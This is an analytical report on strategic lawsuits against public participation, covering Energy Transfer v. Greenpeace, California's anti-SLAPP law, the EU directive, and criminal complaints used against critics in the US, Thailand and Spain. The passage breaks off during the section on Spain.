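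That could make the count too high, but other problems make it too low. It leaves out every threat that silenced a critic before anyone went to court. Some targets don't report suits because they fear retaliation, and others face too many suits to list. CASE also leaves out cases it cannot verify, such as 71 suits that an Armenian organisation recorded in 2022 and 2023. The 696 active suits in Croatia are equal to more than half of CASE's total for the continent over 15 years. Many of the Croatian suits may be ordinary libel claims, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the count depends on how suits are classified.

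CASE's numbers are weak evidence for its claim that the problem is growing. Its total is cumulative, so it can only go up unless researchers remove cases. CASE initially counted 161 new suits for 2022, 166 for 2023 and 167 for 2024, which is nearly flat. These counts may rise as older cases come to light. The 2024 report also applied a stricter test to exclude state censorship, which makes it harder to compare with earlier editions.

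National figures have a similar weakness. Of the countries Blueprint for Free Speech lists, Italy had the most cases in 2024, with 21, and Germany had 20. A German advice centre for targets opened in May of that year and has since dealt with about 40 potential cases. Some of Germany's cases may be on the list because targets now have somewhere to report them. The data are more useful for seeing who sues whom, and over what, than for estimating how common these lawsuits are.

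### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The biggest dispute over the label concerns the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries oil nearly 2,000 kilometres from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses the Missouri River close to the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, and the tribe feared for its water supply and burial grounds. In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped nearby in protest.

Energy Transfer, the developer, sued Greenpeace International, two American Greenpeace organisations and several other groups in federal court in August 2017, after finishing the pipeline. It accused them of racketeering, defamation and interference with its business. In its announcement, which appears in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interlocutory judgment of 3 June 2026* (2026), the company said that "rogue environmental groups and militant individuals" had lied to raise donations and had funded "eco-terrorists".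 Its chief executive at the time told CNBC that "they're going to pay for this".

A federal judge dismissed Energy Transfer's case on 14 February 2019. He threw out the racketeering claims permanently but left the company free to refile its other claims (Buxbaum, 2026, *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction*). A week later, the company refiled them in a state court in Morton County, where much of the protest had taken place. It demanded $300 million, plus punitive damages of up to twice that sum.

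Energy Transfer's case against Greenpeace concerned conduct as well as speech. The company said that Greenpeace had given protesters supplies, information and training to help them commit crimes that would stop construction. Its chief executive said that protesters had burned equipment, tried to cut holes in the pipeline and delayed the project by about 90 days. The company also said that Greenpeace had lied to the company's banks and the public, for instance by claiming that the pipeline ran through tribal land and that the company had not consulted the tribe. According to Prairie Public's *Jury finds Greenpeace at fault for protest damages* (2025), Energy Transfer's lead lawyer put the damage at $265 million to $340 million, and said that the company regarded protest as an "inherent American right" but that Greenpeace had gone too far.

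Greenpeace replied that Native Americans had led the protests and that it had helped only because they asked. Some Native organisers and police officers testified that nobody at the camps saw Greenpeace as a leader. Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund said they had never sent employees to the camps or paid for the protests. Greenpeace International says it only signed an open letter, with more than 500 other organisations, asking banks to pause funding for the pipeline.

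In March 2025, after six years of pretrial litigation and a trial of more than three weeks, nine jurors unanimously found for the company and awarded it about $667 million. They found Greenpeace USA liable on almost all the claims and for more than $400 million of the total. They cleared Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund of responsibility for what protesters did at the protests, but found both liable for defamation and for interfering with the company's business. They also found Greenpeace International liable for conspiracy.

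The judge, James Gion, cut the award to $345 million in October 2025. *Judge Slashes Jury Damages in Greenpeace Case to $345 Million* (Dubensky, 2025) reports that some of the damages had no legal basis, counted the same harm twice or exceeded the legal limit on punitive damages. Gion let other findings stand because a reasonable jury could have reached them on the evidence, according to *Judge Cuts Greenpeace Pipeline Protest Penalty In Half to $345 Million* (Dura, 2025). Greenpeace International's share is now about $64 million. Energy Transfer said it would appeal to restore the original sum.

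On 2 November 2026 Gion refused Greenpeace's request for a new trial, and Greenpeace said it would appeal to the state's Supreme Court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace had argued that a Morton County jury could not be impartial because many residents had bad memories of the protests, the local economy depends on energy, and somebody had sent out mailings against the protests before the trial. Gion answered that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial. He left Greenpeace's complaints about his legal rulings to the appeal court.

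A group of lawyers and academics who watched all 18 days of the trial also called it unfair in a 40-page report, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The group calls itself independent, but one of its members, Steven Donziger, spent years suing the oil company Chevron on behalf of Indigenous people in Ecuador. The group is therefore not neutral, though its criticisms may be right.

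#### Was it a SLAPP?

Energy Transfer denies that its suit was a SLAPP, and its best argument is the jury's findings. Merriam and Benson's definition requires a suit to lack merit. Nine jurors accepted this claim and it survived a sceptical review of the damages, so it is hard to say that it lacked merit, at least until an appeal court rules otherwise. Canan and Pring's definition does not mention merit, but it covers suits over what people say to officials or voters, whereas much of this suit concerned damage to property and a campaign aimed at banks.

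The label fits some defendants better than others. A company whose machines were burned has an ordinary reason to sue an organisation it believes encouraged the people who burned them, and the jury held Greenpeace USA responsible for harm of that kind. Greenpeace International's liability came from its part in the campaign to make banks withdraw and from promoting demonstrations at which other people broke the law. Those activities are much closer to speech, and the sum is large for what Greenpeace International says it did.

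The heads of Greenpeace USA and the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by the National Sea Grant Law Center, warned that the case would make people who join a protest liable for the actions of strangers. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, who welcomed the verdict, expected it to deter Greenpeace and its allies, who he said "can think twice now about doing it again".

The chief executive's remarks on television that his critics were going to pay are fairly weak evidence of an improper motive. He might have said this to frighten them off, or because he believed that they had lied about his company and cost it millions. The racketeering suit is better evidence, because it included accusations of terrorism and drug trafficking against campaigners and a judge dismissed it before trial.

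#### The counter-suit in Amsterdam

North Dakota has no law against SLAPPs, so Greenpeace International looked for one elsewhere. In February 2025, two weeks before the trial, it sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam, where Greenpeace International is based. It asked the court to declare the company's two American suits abusive and to make the company pay for the harm they had caused.

Energy Transfer asked the North Dakota courts to stop this. Gion refused, but the state's Supreme Court overruled him in May 2026 (*Energy Transfer, et al. v. Gion, et al*, 2026). The majority thought that Greenpeace International was trying to cancel the jury's verdict in a foreign court when it should have appealed. The chief justice dissented and would have left the decision to Gion, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Gion*. Buxbaum, a law professor, also criticizes the ruling.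 She argues that letting the Dutch case go ahead while trying to control which issues the Dutch judges can consider may show them less respect than blocking the case altogether.

The Amsterdam court decided in June that it could hear the case. It held that the European Union's directive on SLAPPs did not apply, because Energy Transfer had filed both suits years before the directive came into force. Van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) question this reasoning in *Dutch Court Establishes Jurisdiction in the Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Case*. They point out that nothing in the directive's text excludes older suits, and that the court's approach would leave people unprotected in the longest-running cases.

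The judges relied on ordinary Dutch law instead, which required some of the harm to have occurred in the Netherlands. Greenpeace International said that it had frozen hiring there because of its legal costs and had moved staff from campaigns to its defence. The judges accepted, for the purpose of deciding whether they could hear the case, that the suits had cost it money and taken employees away from their normal work. They also refused to wait until the American case was over.

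In August, following the Supreme Court's instructions, Gion gave Greenpeace International 14 days to withdraw any claim that would require the Dutch judges to find that the North Dakota case lacked a legal foundation. The North Dakota District Court's *Order and Anti-Suit Injunction* (2026) also bars the group from seeking money that would offset the jury's award. Greenpeace International can still ask the Dutch court for compensation over the 2017 racketeering suit and over what Energy Transfer has said about it outside court.

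## Laws that let courts dismiss abusive lawsuits early

Most American states let defendants file an anti-SLAPP motion, which asks a judge to dismiss claims about their speech before the expensive part of the case begins. The motion is meant to keep the defendant's legal costs down, and if it succeeds, the plaintiff usually has to pay those costs. Greenpeace could not file one in North Dakota, where it was sued.

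### California's statute

California passed its anti-SLAPP law in 1992, and several other states copied it. Tate writes in *California's Anti-SLAPP Legislation* that the law aims to end abusive lawsuits early and without great cost to the target.

Under the current text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a defendant has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file the motion. She must first show that the claim arises from protected speech. This includes anything she said to a legislature, court or other official body, or about an issue before one, and anything she said in a public forum on a matter of public interest. It also includes other conduct that furthers free speech on a public issue.

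If the defendant shows this, the plaintiff has to establish a probability that he will win. California's courts interpret "probability" less strictly than the word suggests. He needs a legally sound claim and enough evidence to support a verdict if a jury believed it, and the judge does not decide who is telling the truth. If he lacks either, the judge strikes out the claim.

Discovery stops from when the defendant files the motion until the judge rules, though the judge can allow specific requests for a good reason. The court should hold a hearing within 30 days if its calendar permits. A defendant who wins the motion recovers legal fees from the plaintiff, but a plaintiff who defeats it recovers fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant only to cause delay. Either side can appeal the ruling.

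The legislature complains in the statute's opening lines of suits that people bring "primarily to chill" free speech, but the judge considers only what the claim is about and how strong it is, not why the plaintiff sued. This avoids the difficulty that Merriam and Benson had with proving an ulterior purpose. It also means that a sincere plaintiff with a weak case loses, while a spiteful plaintiff with a good case can continue.

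### Blackman v. Substack

In December 2021, San Francisco police arrested Maury Blackman, the chief executive of the data company Premise Data, on suspicion of felony domestic violence. Prosecutors brought no charges, and in February 2022 a court sealed the records. The police still released their report to a lawyer through the city's public records portal (Gougherty, 2026, *California court protects journalist's reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case*). A confidential source sent it to Jack Poulson, a journalist who writes a Substack newsletter about surveillance companies. Poulson published the report after checking its details with the police, who did not mention that it was sealed.

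Before suing, Blackman seems to have tried a cheaper way to get the reporting removed, through the San Francisco City Attorney's office. In the autumn of 2024 the office sent three letters demanding that Poulson and Substack take it down, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The letters cited a state law that sets a penalty of up to $2,500 for spreading information about a sealed arrest. In *Declaration of Eugene Volokh* (2024), the law professor who founded the blog describes reading emails in which the city's lawyer discussed the matter with Blackman and Blackman's lawyer. When free speech groups later challenged the law in court, state and city officials did not defend it.

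On 3 October 2024 Blackman sued Poulson, Substack, Amazon Web Services (which hosted Substack's site) and Tech Inquiry, a research organisation linked to Poulson. His complaint had 15 counts, including defamation, negligence and interference with his business. He sued as "John Doe", asked for a temporary order against the defendants and then asked permission to stay anonymous, which the court refused. The defendants filed anti-SLAPP motions in early December, and the court granted all of them on 14 February 2025, according to the list of filings in EFF's *Blackman v. Substack, et al*. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, represented Poulson.)

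The first step was fairly easy for the defendants. The judge treated Poulson's newsletter as a public forum because it had at least 3,000 subscribers and had covered Premise Data before (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Blackman's arrest was a matter of public interest because he ran a company with government contracts and held a security clearance.

Blackman had a better argument at the second step, because a court had sealed his records and state law prohibited spreading them. But the First Amendment generally bars officials from punishing someone for publishing true, lawfully obtained information on a public matter. The judge found no evidence that the defendants had known about the sealing before Poulson published, according to EFF, and none of the 15 counts survived.

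The California Court of Appeal agreed on 29 September 2026, in *Blackman v. Substack*. It also held that Substack and Tech Inquiry could rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Gougherty points out that the ruling leaves the sealing law in place. The ruling also depends on the police having released the report and Poulson having obtained it lawfully, so a reporter who had stolen it could not count on the same result.

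Poulson won in four and a half months, but it took almost two years for the win to be secure. The motions also stopped discovery, which Blackman might have used to look for Poulson's source.

#### Who paid

Three of the defendants, but not Amazon, asked for their costs in a motion that EFF (2025) has published. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Minutes* (2025) record the outcome.

| Defendant | Asked for | Received | Share |
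|---|---|---|---|
| Substack | $516,478 | $225,809 | 44% |
| Poulson | $157,426 | $145,362 | 92% |
| Tech Inquiry | $60,820 | $40,280 | 66% |

Together, the defendants recovered about $411,000 of roughly $735,000 in legal fees, or 56%. Judge Christine Van Aken excluded their work opposing the temporary order and Blackman's anonymity, because California law covers only costs connected with the anti-SLAPP motion. She also cut the hours of Substack's lawyers from 592.5 to 250, partly because of vague billing and duplicated work. Blackman had argued that he should pay for only one motion, since the defendants' arguments overlapped. Van Aken rejected this because the fee rule is meant to encourage people sued over their speech to hire lawyers.

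Because of the exclusions, a plaintiff who begins with emergency requests can make the defendant spend money that the defendant won't get back, even after winning everything. Blackman still faced a bill of more than $400,000 on top of his own lawyers' fees, which would deter most people but perhaps not someone very rich who badly wants an article gone.

Unlike most targets, Poulson also had help from EFF and from Substack, which runs a legal support programme for its writers. In *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (2026), Substack said it would spend the $240,000 it expected to recover on defending the next journalist. A target without such backers has to find a lawyer who will wait to be paid, though the fee rule makes that easier. California also lets a target sue for malicious prosecution after a court has struck out the original case. In *Soukup v. Hafif*, the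 California Supreme Court called this a "SLAPPback", the legislature's word for it.

### Other states and the federal courts

By the end of 2025, nearly 40 states and the District of Columbia had an anti-SLAPP law. These laws vary a lot, and the narrowest cover little more than statements to government bodies. In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, published the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA) to make state anti-SLAPP laws more alike. At least ten states have adopted it or a close variant.

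UPEPA follows California's two steps but changes some details. A motion normally halts all proceedings between the two sides, not just discovery, and the judge must rule within 60 days of the hearing. The plaintiff needs evidence for every essential element of the claim. Even then, the defendant can win by showing that the claim fails as a matter of law or that the two sides do not really disagree about the facts. The act also excludes claims against businesses over what they say to sell their goods and services. California added a similar exception in 2003, after companies used its statute against consumers.

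A plaintiff may be able to avoid these laws by suing in federal court, which can hear state-law claims if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Congress has not passed an anti-SLAPP law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether to apply the states' laws. According to DBL Law's *Recent SCOTUS Ruling on Certificate of Merit Laws May Have Broader Implications*, the First and Ninth Circuits apply them, while at least the Second, Fifth and Eleventh do not.

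#### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Ninth Circuit covers California, so a federal judge there could apply the state's law against Elon Musk's social media company, X. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X said CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts, and that this had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. X did not sue for defamation.

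Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024, writing that "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Slams Elon Musk For Filing Vexatious SLAPP Suit Against Critic*, 2024). He noted that the complaint began by accusing CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive advertisers away. He held that scraping posts for a report is a form of newsgathering, so X's claims, even as X described them, arose from protected activity. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks CCDH's research is shoddy but agreed that the suit was an attack on speech.

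X appealed. It described its claims as "vanilla breach of contract", according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), and accused Breyer of turning them into a defamation case it had never brought. It also argued that CCDH is an activist group and was not gathering news, as MediaPost reported in *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. But by X's account, advertisers left because of what they read in the reports, so most of the money it wanted was for the effects of speech. X would have a stronger case if it had asked only for the cost of the scraping, since companies have ordinary reasons to restrict scraping.

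The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments, and one doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

#### A shrinking law

Even in the Ninth Circuit, defendants get less protection from California's statute in federal court than they would in state court. The statute's automatic halt to discovery does not apply because it conflicts with federal procedure (Advocate Magazine, *You just got SLAPPed; What now?*). In October 2025, eleven of the circuit's judges unanimously held that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*).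 The case, Gopher Media v. Melone, arose from a dispute over parking spaces at a San Diego pizzeria (Jenner & Block, *An Erie October Surprise*). The judges left open whether the statute should apply in federal court at all.

In January 2026 the Supreme Court made it less likely that federal courts will apply state anti-SLAPP laws. Berk v. Choy was about a Delaware law that requires people suing for medical malpractice to file an expert's statement supporting their claim. The court held that federal courts cannot apply such a law, because the federal rules already determine what a plaintiff has to provide at the start (Chance and Cuff, 2026, *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court*). Anti-SLAPP laws also make plaintiffs produce evidence early, and Ehrlich (2026) argues in *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents* that the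 same reasoning applies to California's. Bloomberg Government's *A Sleeper Supreme Court Case Opens Door to More Frivolous Suits* is more cautious, because the states' laws differ and some may survive.

If federal courts stop applying these laws, a defendant can still ask them to dismiss a claim that has no legal basis, but she loses the early test of the plaintiff's evidence and probably the chance to recover her costs. The New York Times recovered its costs under New York's law by bringing a second lawsuit. After a federal judge dismissed a defamation suit that the actor Justin Baldoni's company, Wayfarer Studios, had brought against it, the newspaper sued Wayfarer in state court and won $171,616 (Global News' *Justin Baldoni's Wayfarer Studios must pay New York Times $171K in damages*). Unlike a large newspaper, few individual critics can afford a second lawsuit to recover the costs of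 the first.

### The European directive

The European Union adopted its directive in April 2024. It tells member states to give their courts several powers:

- **Early dismissal.** A judge can dismiss a claim that is "manifestly unfounded". If the defendant asks for this, the plaintiff has to substantiate his claim.
- **Security for costs.** A judge can make the plaintiff put up money in advance to cover the costs of the case, including the defendant's lawyers.
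- **Costs and penalties.** If the suit was abusive, the plaintiff can have to pay for the whole defence, within reason, and face a penalty or an equivalent measure such as paying compensation.
- **Protection from foreign suits.** Courts have to refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU against someone who lives in it, if the suit was manifestly unfounded or abusive by local standards. The target can also sue at home for the harm that an abusive foreign case caused.

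Early dismissal under the directive is weaker than in California, where the plaintiff loses unless he can show some evidence for his claim. In *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026), van Houtert and Pasqua report doubts about how useful it will be, since courts rarely find a claim manifestly unfounded, which is the test the directive sets. A suit can also be abusive without meeting that test, and its target may then have to go through a full trial before the rules on costs and penalties help her.

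#### Slow progress

The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 7 May 2026. Denmark has an opt-out. According to van Houtert and Pasqua's *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026), seven of the other 26 states had a final law by then: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Hungary had not started.

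On 15 July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings over transposition of the Anti-SLAPP Directive against 14 states: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Spain. According to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026), they have two months to reply. If their answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can send a formal opinion and eventually take them to the EU's Court of Justice. Germany's bill was close to completion in May, but Italy and Hungary had made little or no measurable progress by July, according to the International Press Institute's *EU* (2026).

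Some governments are doing the minimum. The Dutch bill changes only the rules on security for costs and does not create the new right to sue at home over a foreign case. If an American company sues another Dutch group, that group may therefore have to prove, as Greenpeace International did in Amsterdam, that some of its financial harm occurred in the Netherlands. In Belgium and Malta, a target also has to wait until the foreign case ends before a court at home can hear her claim.

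#### Which cases it covers

The directive applies only to civil cases with cross-border implications, but it defines these broadly. A case counts as cross-border unless both parties are based in the same country as the court and every other relevant element of the dispute is in that country too. If a French company sues a French reporter in Paris over an article about its mine in Romania, a judge could well find that the directive applies. Fewer than one in ten of the lawsuits in CASE's collection crossed a border, but that count uses a narrower definition and so understates the directive's reach. By how much depends on which elements judges treat as relevant. Van Houtert and Pasqua think several governments have overlooked how broad the directive's definition is.

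Laws limited to cross-border cases will still leave out many disputes. Malta's new law has this limit, so it would probably not have helped the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia when the businessman Silvio Debono sued her 19 times in one day. Both were Maltese, and he sued in Malta over land there, which makes a foreign element hard to find. Lithuania and Slovenia chose to protect people in domestic cases as well, as did Poland, whose law the International Press Institute recommends as a model.

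The directive also leaves out criminal cases, which make up about a fifth of CASE's collection. Many European countries still treat defamation as a crime, and van Houtert and Pasqua warn that people who can no longer sue easily may file criminal complaints instead.

### The United Kingdom

The UK passed its first anti-SLAPP provisions in 2023, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act. They apply to England and Wales and protect only people who disclose information about economic crime in the public interest. That would cover much reporting on corruption, but not a campaigner whom a developer sues over a wetland.

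Where the provisions apply, they are tougher on plaintiffs than California's law. A judge can strike out the claim unless the plaintiff shows that he is more likely than not to win at trial. Judges also could not normally order the defendant to pay the plaintiff's costs. But the judge must first find that the plaintiff meant to cause the defendant distress, expense or other harm beyond what properly conducted litigation involves. This requires the judge to decide the plaintiff's motive, which California's law avoids, and a careful plaintiff with good lawyers will leave little evidence of it.

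The act left the procedure to rules of court, which did not yet exist when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. A private member's bill that would have covered every subject of public interest lapsed at the same time.

### Objections

Anti-SLAPP laws can shut out people with good claims. Someone who sues over a false story may need to prove that the publisher knew it was false, and the best evidence is likely to be in the publisher's emails. An anti-SLAPP motion stops discovery, which the plaintiff needs to get those emails. He also has little time to prepare, and in California's state courts he cannot amend his complaint once the defendant has filed the motion, according to Advocate Magazine, which is written for plaintiffs' lawyers.

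The supreme courts of Washington in 2015 and Minnesota in 2017 struck down their states' early-dismissal laws because they violated the right to a jury trial. Washington's law had required plaintiffs to produce "clear and convincing" evidence, usually without discovery. Both states later adopted versions of the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA), which demands less of plaintiffs. In Sweden, judges can rule on early dismissal without a hearing, and van Houtert and Pasqua report concerns that this is unfair to plaintiffs.

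Defenders of the laws answer that they set a low standard that stops only claims with almost no support, and that judges can allow discovery when a plaintiff has good reason. That seems right for most cases, including Blackman's, where the deciding facts were hardly disputed. It is less convincing when the defendant holds the evidence, because permission for discovery is hard to get, according to Advocate Magazine. Judges could answer much of this objection by allowing discovery more readily.

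A second complaint is that defendants use the motions to delay. In California's state courts, a defendant who loses the motion can appeal at once, and the case against her normally stops until the appeal is over. A company with money can use this to hold up an ordinary business dispute for a year or more. A judge can make the company pay the plaintiff's fees if the motion was frivolous, but a weak motion isn't necessarily frivolous. The Gopher Media ruling ended this tactic in federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, but it also forces some people with good defences to keep fighting after a judge has wrongly denied their motion.

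Public bodies have used the statute too. A local agency in California sued a farmer, Spencer Defty, for breaking a policy it had never published, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *California Supreme Court upholds farmer's First Amendment victory*. The foundation, which represented him, says he countersued to have the policy declared invalid and the agency responded with an anti-SLAPP motion. Defty won, but a law meant to protect citizens who speak to the government had given the agency a way to increase his legal costs. California could prevent this by barring public bodies from filing such motions against the people they regulate.

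Good evidence on how well these laws work is scarce. California requires everyone who files or opposes an anti-SLAPP motion to send a copy of the first page, and any resulting order, to the state's Judicial Council, which must keep a public record for at least three years. Researchers could use these records to work out how often motions succeed and how long they take, but not how many honest plaintiffs gave up, or how many people kept publishing after a lawyer's letter because they knew they could recover their costs.

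## False and purchased criminal complaints

California's anti-SLAPP law does not apply to public prosecutions, and the European directive excludes criminal cases. Someone who wants to punish a critic may therefore do better to accuse her of a crime than to sue her. The state then pays for the investigation, and the critic may go to jail.

Criminal cases made up 21.7% of CASE's European collection, but the share is much higher in Thailand. *Solving SLAPPs* (Farrington and Kaewjullakarn, 2024) reports that the United Nations Development Programme counted 109 SLAPPs filed there by businesses and state-owned companies between 1997 and June 2022, and that 74% were criminal. The difference is partly because Thai law lets people who say they have been defamed bring the criminal case themselves.

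### From complaint to trial

The details vary by country, but most criminal cases go through the stages below. An arrest can come before or after the charge.

| Stage | What can happen to the target | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Often nothing, and she may not know about it | The accuser, by not filing |
| Registration | Police or prosecutors open a file on her | The official who receives it, though many countries require officials to record any complaint that describes a crime |
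| Investigation | Questioning, searches, and the loss of phones and documents | The investigator or prosecutor; a judge can refuse a search warrant |
| Arrest or travel ban | Detention, bail, or being unable to leave the country | Usually a judge |
| Charge | A public accusation and a much larger legal bill | The prosecutor; in some countries a grand jury, or a judge at a preliminary hearing |
| Trial | A fine or prison | The judge or jury, and later the appeal courts |

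The target of a criminal complaint can suffer serious harm well before anyone tests the evidence. In April 2015 a Guatemalan judge barred Orlando López, the lead prosecutor in the country's 2013 genocide trial, from travelling abroad. According to International Justice Monitor's *More Pushback against Prosecutors in Human Rights Cases* (2015), the judge acted after Ricardo Méndez Ruiz, who runs a private group called the Foundation Against Terrorism, filed a complaint about López's public statements.

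An instigator has to get past the people in the last column. He can deceive them, use a legal right to prosecute to bypass some of them, or find an ally among them, sometimes by paying.

### Deceiving an honest prosecutor

Paulette Cooper, a freelance writer in New York, published *The Scandal of Scientology* in 1971. Faced with defamation suits in five countries seeking $15 million, her publisher soon withdrew the book and destroyed most copies, according to *Federal prosecutors unveil the astonishing intrigues of the Scientology church* (2013), a blog's reprint of an old magazine report.

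L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, recommended such suits in 1955. "The purpose of the suit is to harass and discourage rather than to win," he wrote, adding that enough harassment would usually end the career of someone whose position was already precarious. He was discussing people who used Scientology's materials without permission, but the reasoning applies equally to a writer with little money.

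In December 1972 the Church of Scientology in New York received two bomb threats by mail. The letters contained clues pointing to Cooper, according to the press report *Scientology Critics Assail*, and the FBI found her fingerprint on one. In 1973 a federal grand jury indicted her. According to a newspaper article reproduced on the website Lermanet, she eventually volunteered to take a so-called truth serum to convince prosecutors she was innocent. They dropped the charges in 1975. In *The Perils of Paulette* (2024), Cooper says that Scientologists wrote the threats themselves and then called the FBI.

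The best evidence for her account came from the church's own files. In July 1977 the FBI raided its offices in Los Angeles and Washington while investigating how Scientologists had infiltrated government agencies. The agents found a plan from April 1976 called Operation Freakout. A Scientologist who sounded like Cooper would phone a bomb threat to an Arab consulate, and others would get Cooper's fingerprints on a sheet of paper and use it for a written threat. The aim, according to the Boston Globe (1979), was to put her in jail or a mental institution, "or at least to hit her so hard that she drops her attacks".

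According to the commentary in *Scientology Criticism*, a letter attached to the plan predicted it would work because the FBI still believed Cooper had sent the earlier threats. So her first indictment would have made a second false accusation more believable, even though prosecutors had dropped the case.

Nothing suggests that the prosecutors acted in bad faith. They had threatening letters, a fingerprint and a suspect with a known quarrel. Cooper could not have found the church's plan herself, and the FBI found it only because it was investigating something else. Courts later convicted eleven Scientologists, including Hubbard's wife, of crimes connected with the infiltration of government offices, not of framing Cooper.

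Deception on this scale is rare, or at least rarely exposed. It requires forged evidence and several people to keep quiet, and it leaves documents that can be used to imprison the forgers. An instigator with a legal right to prosecute can avoid most of that risk.

### Private prosecution in Thailand

In Thailand, an alleged crime victim can complain to the police, who investigate and advise the public prosecutor, or bring a private prosecution by filing the case directly in court. In a private prosecution, a judge holds a preliminary hearing to decide whether the case should go to trial. Defamation in print or online carries up to two years in prison. According to ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free speech organisation, more than 25,000 criminal defamation cases have been filed since 2015.

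In August 2016, a provincial labour office ordered the poultry company Thammakaset to pay workers 1.7 million baht (about $52,000) in back wages, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thammakaset lawsuits against former workers*. From that year on, the company filed 39 criminal and civil cases against 23 defendants, including workers from Myanmar, labour rights campaigners and journalists. *Thammakaset watch*, by the international human rights federation FIDH, follows the cases up to August 2023.

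Two of the workers had given labour inspectors their timecards as evidence of unpaid overtime, and Thammakaset accused them of theft. Prosecutors declined to take the case because the workers had not acted dishonestly. The company then filed the case privately and added a campaigner as a defendant. A court dismissed it in September 2018, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in July 2019.

Suchanee Cloitre, a television reporter, tweeted about the company in September 2017. As before, prosecutors declined to charge her and Thammakaset filed the case itself, in March 2019. That December a court sentenced her to two years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2020, and the Supreme Court confirmed her acquittal in August 2022, nearly five years after the tweet.

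People who objected to these cases became defendants in new ones. The company prosecuted Angkhana Neelapaijit, a former member of Thailand's human rights commission, and two women who had worked for the group Fortify Rights. All three had written posts supporting other targets. A court acquitted them in August 2023, more than three years after the company filed the last of those cases. Tun Tun Win, one of the workers, learned of a case against him only when he received a summons. He paid bail of 50,000 baht but missed his first hearing, so the court kept the money and issued a warrant for his arrest.

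By August 2023, Thammakaset had not won a lasting judgment in any case that FIDH describes. Its clearest success was a settlement in which the company dropped a five-million-baht claim and one defendant said she regretted it if a video she had shared was misleading.

#### A safeguard that judges do not use

Since 2019, Section 161/1 of Thailand's Criminal Procedure Code has let judges dismiss a private prosecution if the accuser acted in bad faith or distorted the facts to harass the defendant. The accuser cannot then file the same case again. The rule seems aimed at companies like Thammakaset.

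Farrington and Kaewjullakarn examined 36 criminal defamation cases from 2019 to 2023, including some of Thammakaset's. Defendants invoked Section 161/1 in 32% of the cases where it could apply, and judges dismissed none of those cases under it. The researchers say judges did not respond to the requests. FIDH records judges rejecting three such requests in the Thammakaset cases, so the two accounts may differ over what counts as a response.

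Other officials stopped few of the 36 cases. No police investigator recommended against prosecution. Prosecutors declined to proceed in four cases, including three against one woman whose lawyers had sent in written arguments. Judges dismissed two more at preliminary hearings. Some police and prosecutors told the researchers, or were reported as saying, that they feared being sued if they ended a case.

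None of the 36 cases produced a conviction that survived appeal, and they lasted almost two years on average. The lack of lasting convictions is less surprising because the researchers chose cases with the hallmarks of a SLAPP, which included having no legal basis or an accuser whose earlier cases had failed. Section 161/1 was meant to catch these cases, which makes its failure more striking.

A company can also avoid Section 161/1, which covers only private prosecutions, by going to the public prosecutor and then joining the case as a co-plaintiff. Almost half of the 36 cases were public prosecutions. If the prosecutor refuses, the company can still file privately, as Thammakaset did.

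The International Commission of Jurists (2026) adds that Section 161/1 does not define bad faith or guarantee a right to appeal. The organisation had not seen a SLAPP dismissed under Section 161/1, though Thai court officials told it that judges had used the 2019 rules in some cases. The justice ministry proposed a broader anti-SLAPP law in early 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the proposal had not reached the cabinet by April 2026, when Thailand's human rights commission called for such a law.

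### Spain's popular accusation

Thailand limits private prosecution to people who claim to be victims, but Spain's constitution lets citizens bring or join a criminal case even if the alleged crime did not affect them. Associations and political parties also use this right, called the popular accusation. The accuser needs a lawyer and usually has to deposit a bond.

A criminal complaint can expose people to prosecution for offending an organised group. In 2017 the actor Willy Toledo insulted God and the Virgin Mary in a Facebook post defending women who had staged a mock religious procession. An association of Christian lawyers filed a complaint. Police arrested Toledo in September 2018 after he refused to appear before a judge, and a court acquitted him in 2020.

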